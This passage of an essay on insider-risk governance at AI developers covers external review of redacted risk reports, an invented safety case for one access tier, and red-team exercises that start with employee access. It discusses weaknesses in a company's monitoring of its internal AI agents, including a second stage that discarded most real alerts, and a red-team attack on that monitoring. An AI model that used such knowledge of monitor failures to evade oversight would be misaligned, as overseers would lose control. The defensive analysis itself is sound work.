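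Independent reviewers offer a reasonable compromise. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text of a pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 report, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark any conclusion that depended on private evidence, so that readers would know where they had to trust its judgement. A reviewer could assess safeguards against insiders in the same way, by reading the annex, observing a test and publishing a verdict without the details.

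Anthropic's policy requires a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review of all or part of any report. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve them, and the company can withhold information from them only for legal reasons. But the policy applies to Risk Reports, so if Anthropic wrote a separate annex on insiders for regulators, the reviewers might never see it.

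A developer could publish some of the evidence without much danger. A malicious employee would gain almost nothing from reading that about 40 people can use a helpful-only model, but the public would learn a lot if the figure rose to 4,000 the next year. Delaney and colleagues would put such figures in the confidential annex, which seems too cautious. The developer could also publish the date of its last insider test and, after fixing any weaknesses, whether the testers succeeded.

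At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, so they would be judging the evidence about themselves. Somebody who reports to neither of them should write the part about executives and send it directly to the board and the regulator.

### A safety case for one access tier

A safety case is easier to write for a single access tier than for insiders in general, who have very different kinds of access. For example, it might cover 40 people on a developer's biology testing team who can query a helpful-only version of the developer's newest model through one internal interface, but can't fine-tune the model or read its weights.

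| Part of the case | Content (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, this access will not significantly raise the risk of a biological catastrophe above what public models already allow |
| Evidence about means | In a trial, trained biologists did somewhat better with this model than with public ones, but still failed at several essential steps |
| Evidence about motive | All 40 people passed background checks, and the company has confidential help for anyone under pressure |
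| Evidence about opportunity | The interface logs every session; reviewers outside the team caught a red team with the same access in 28 of 30 exercises, each time within three days |
| Assumptions | Nobody else can reach the model; the team can't alter the logs; serious help takes weeks of conversation |
| What would defeat it | Traffic from a 41st person; missing logs; a trial in which people complete every step; an exercise that goes unnoticed for two weeks; a more capable version of the model |

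The claim would still hold if one of the 40 people were malicious. It depends mainly on reviewers noticing misuse within days when the insider would need weeks to succeed. This is also the weakest point in the argument, because a biologist stuck on a single step might need only one afternoon with the model, and a review three days later would be too late. The trial should therefore measure how much people gain from a single session as well as from several weeks of use. If one session is enough, the developer needs either a classifier that blocks answers immediately, at least for the most dangerous steps, or a shorter list of people.

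The result of 28 out of 30 is good, but the failure rate could still be as high as 20%, at 95% confidence. With a 20% failure rate, a one in 10,000 yearly chance of malice and a 1% chance of catastrophe after a failure, the estimated risk is one in 125,000 a year. The developer could include this estimate, but the claim shouldn't depend on it, because two of the inputs aren't based on evidence.

The assumption about who has access also needs regular testing. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers had missed all the traffic on its human feedback platforms, so a company can be wrong by tens of thousands of people about who is exempt. The imaginary developer should compare its list of 40 names with the accounts that send requests, and suspend access if they don't match.

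This case covers only questions about biology. The developer would need separate cases, with different evidence, for people who can fine-tune the model or copy it. A trial of how much the model helps biologists provides almost no evidence about whether an engineer could insert a backdoor. Each case should also expire, because a new model or a larger team could make the old evidence misleading.

### A red team that starts with an employee's access

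In the imaginary case, most of the evidence about opportunity comes from a red team whose members get the same accounts, devices and permissions as a real employee in the tier. They try to achieve the goals a malicious colleague might have, using harmless substitutes such as a dummy file instead of a model's weights. Only a few people know about the exercise, so the rest of the staff react as they normally would.

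Such a team can find out how many people actually have access. If a tester with a salesperson's account can reach the helpful-only model through a forgotten internal tool, the tier may have thousands of members instead of 40. The team can also measure how often the controls stop an attempt and how long it takes for anyone to ask questions, and check whether investigators can work out afterwards what happened.

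A small number of red-team exercises leaves a lot of doubt. The controls would have to stop the red team 29 times in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that they fail less than 10% of the time. Even this holds only if the attempts are independent, and they usually aren't, because the same testers tend to repeat the methods they know. The developer should use different testers and let some of them study the controls beforehand, because real insiders may have worked with those controls for years.

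Each exercise should continue until somebody stops the tester or the tester succeeds. An alarm should not end the exercise, because another part of the system may discard it. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents has a second stage that removes false alarms. According to Mowshowitz, this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems that the first stage had found.

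The METR employee who attacked that monitoring found no new weakness as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first took this as good news, then changed his mind because it meant the company was still running the monitoring with serious known weaknesses. The exercise concerned misbehaving models, and no developer seems to have published a comparable test of its defences against human insiders.

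A red team can also test how staff respond to authority. With the board's permission, a tester could send an engineer a request, apparently from an executive, for an exemption without the usual approval. Engineers who know about such tests have a good excuse to refuse a real request, since they can say they thought it was a test.

The red team also adds risk, because its members learn exactly where the controls fail and their reports would be very useful to a thief. The company has to count the team as an access tier, limit who can read its findings, and fix the worst problems quickly.

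Motive is the main thing a red team can't measure. Its members attack the company because that is their job, so their success rate can't be used to estimate how many employees would try. They also have permission, while a real insider risks prison. Fear may deter many people and make the others slower and more careful than the testers. An insider working for a foreign intelligence service could wait a year for the right moment and get specialist help, which is hard to imitate in an exercise that lasts a few weeks.

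Recruitment is just as difficult to test. A company could have actors pose as recruiters for a foreign buyer and count how many employees report the approach. This would show whether staff recognise such approaches and know where to report them, but not how many would accept a real offer, because an employee who keeps quiet may be tempted, embarrassed or busy. Too many of these tests would also teach people to distrust one another. Coercion is even harder to test, because no responsible company can threaten an employee's family as an experiment.

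Developers could learn more about how often insiders turn malicious by sharing their cases confidentially. Ten companies with 3,000 such employees each would accumulate 30,000 person-years in one year, the amount needed to support the one-in-10,000 figure if nobody turned malicious. The count would still miss any malicious insiders who were never caught.
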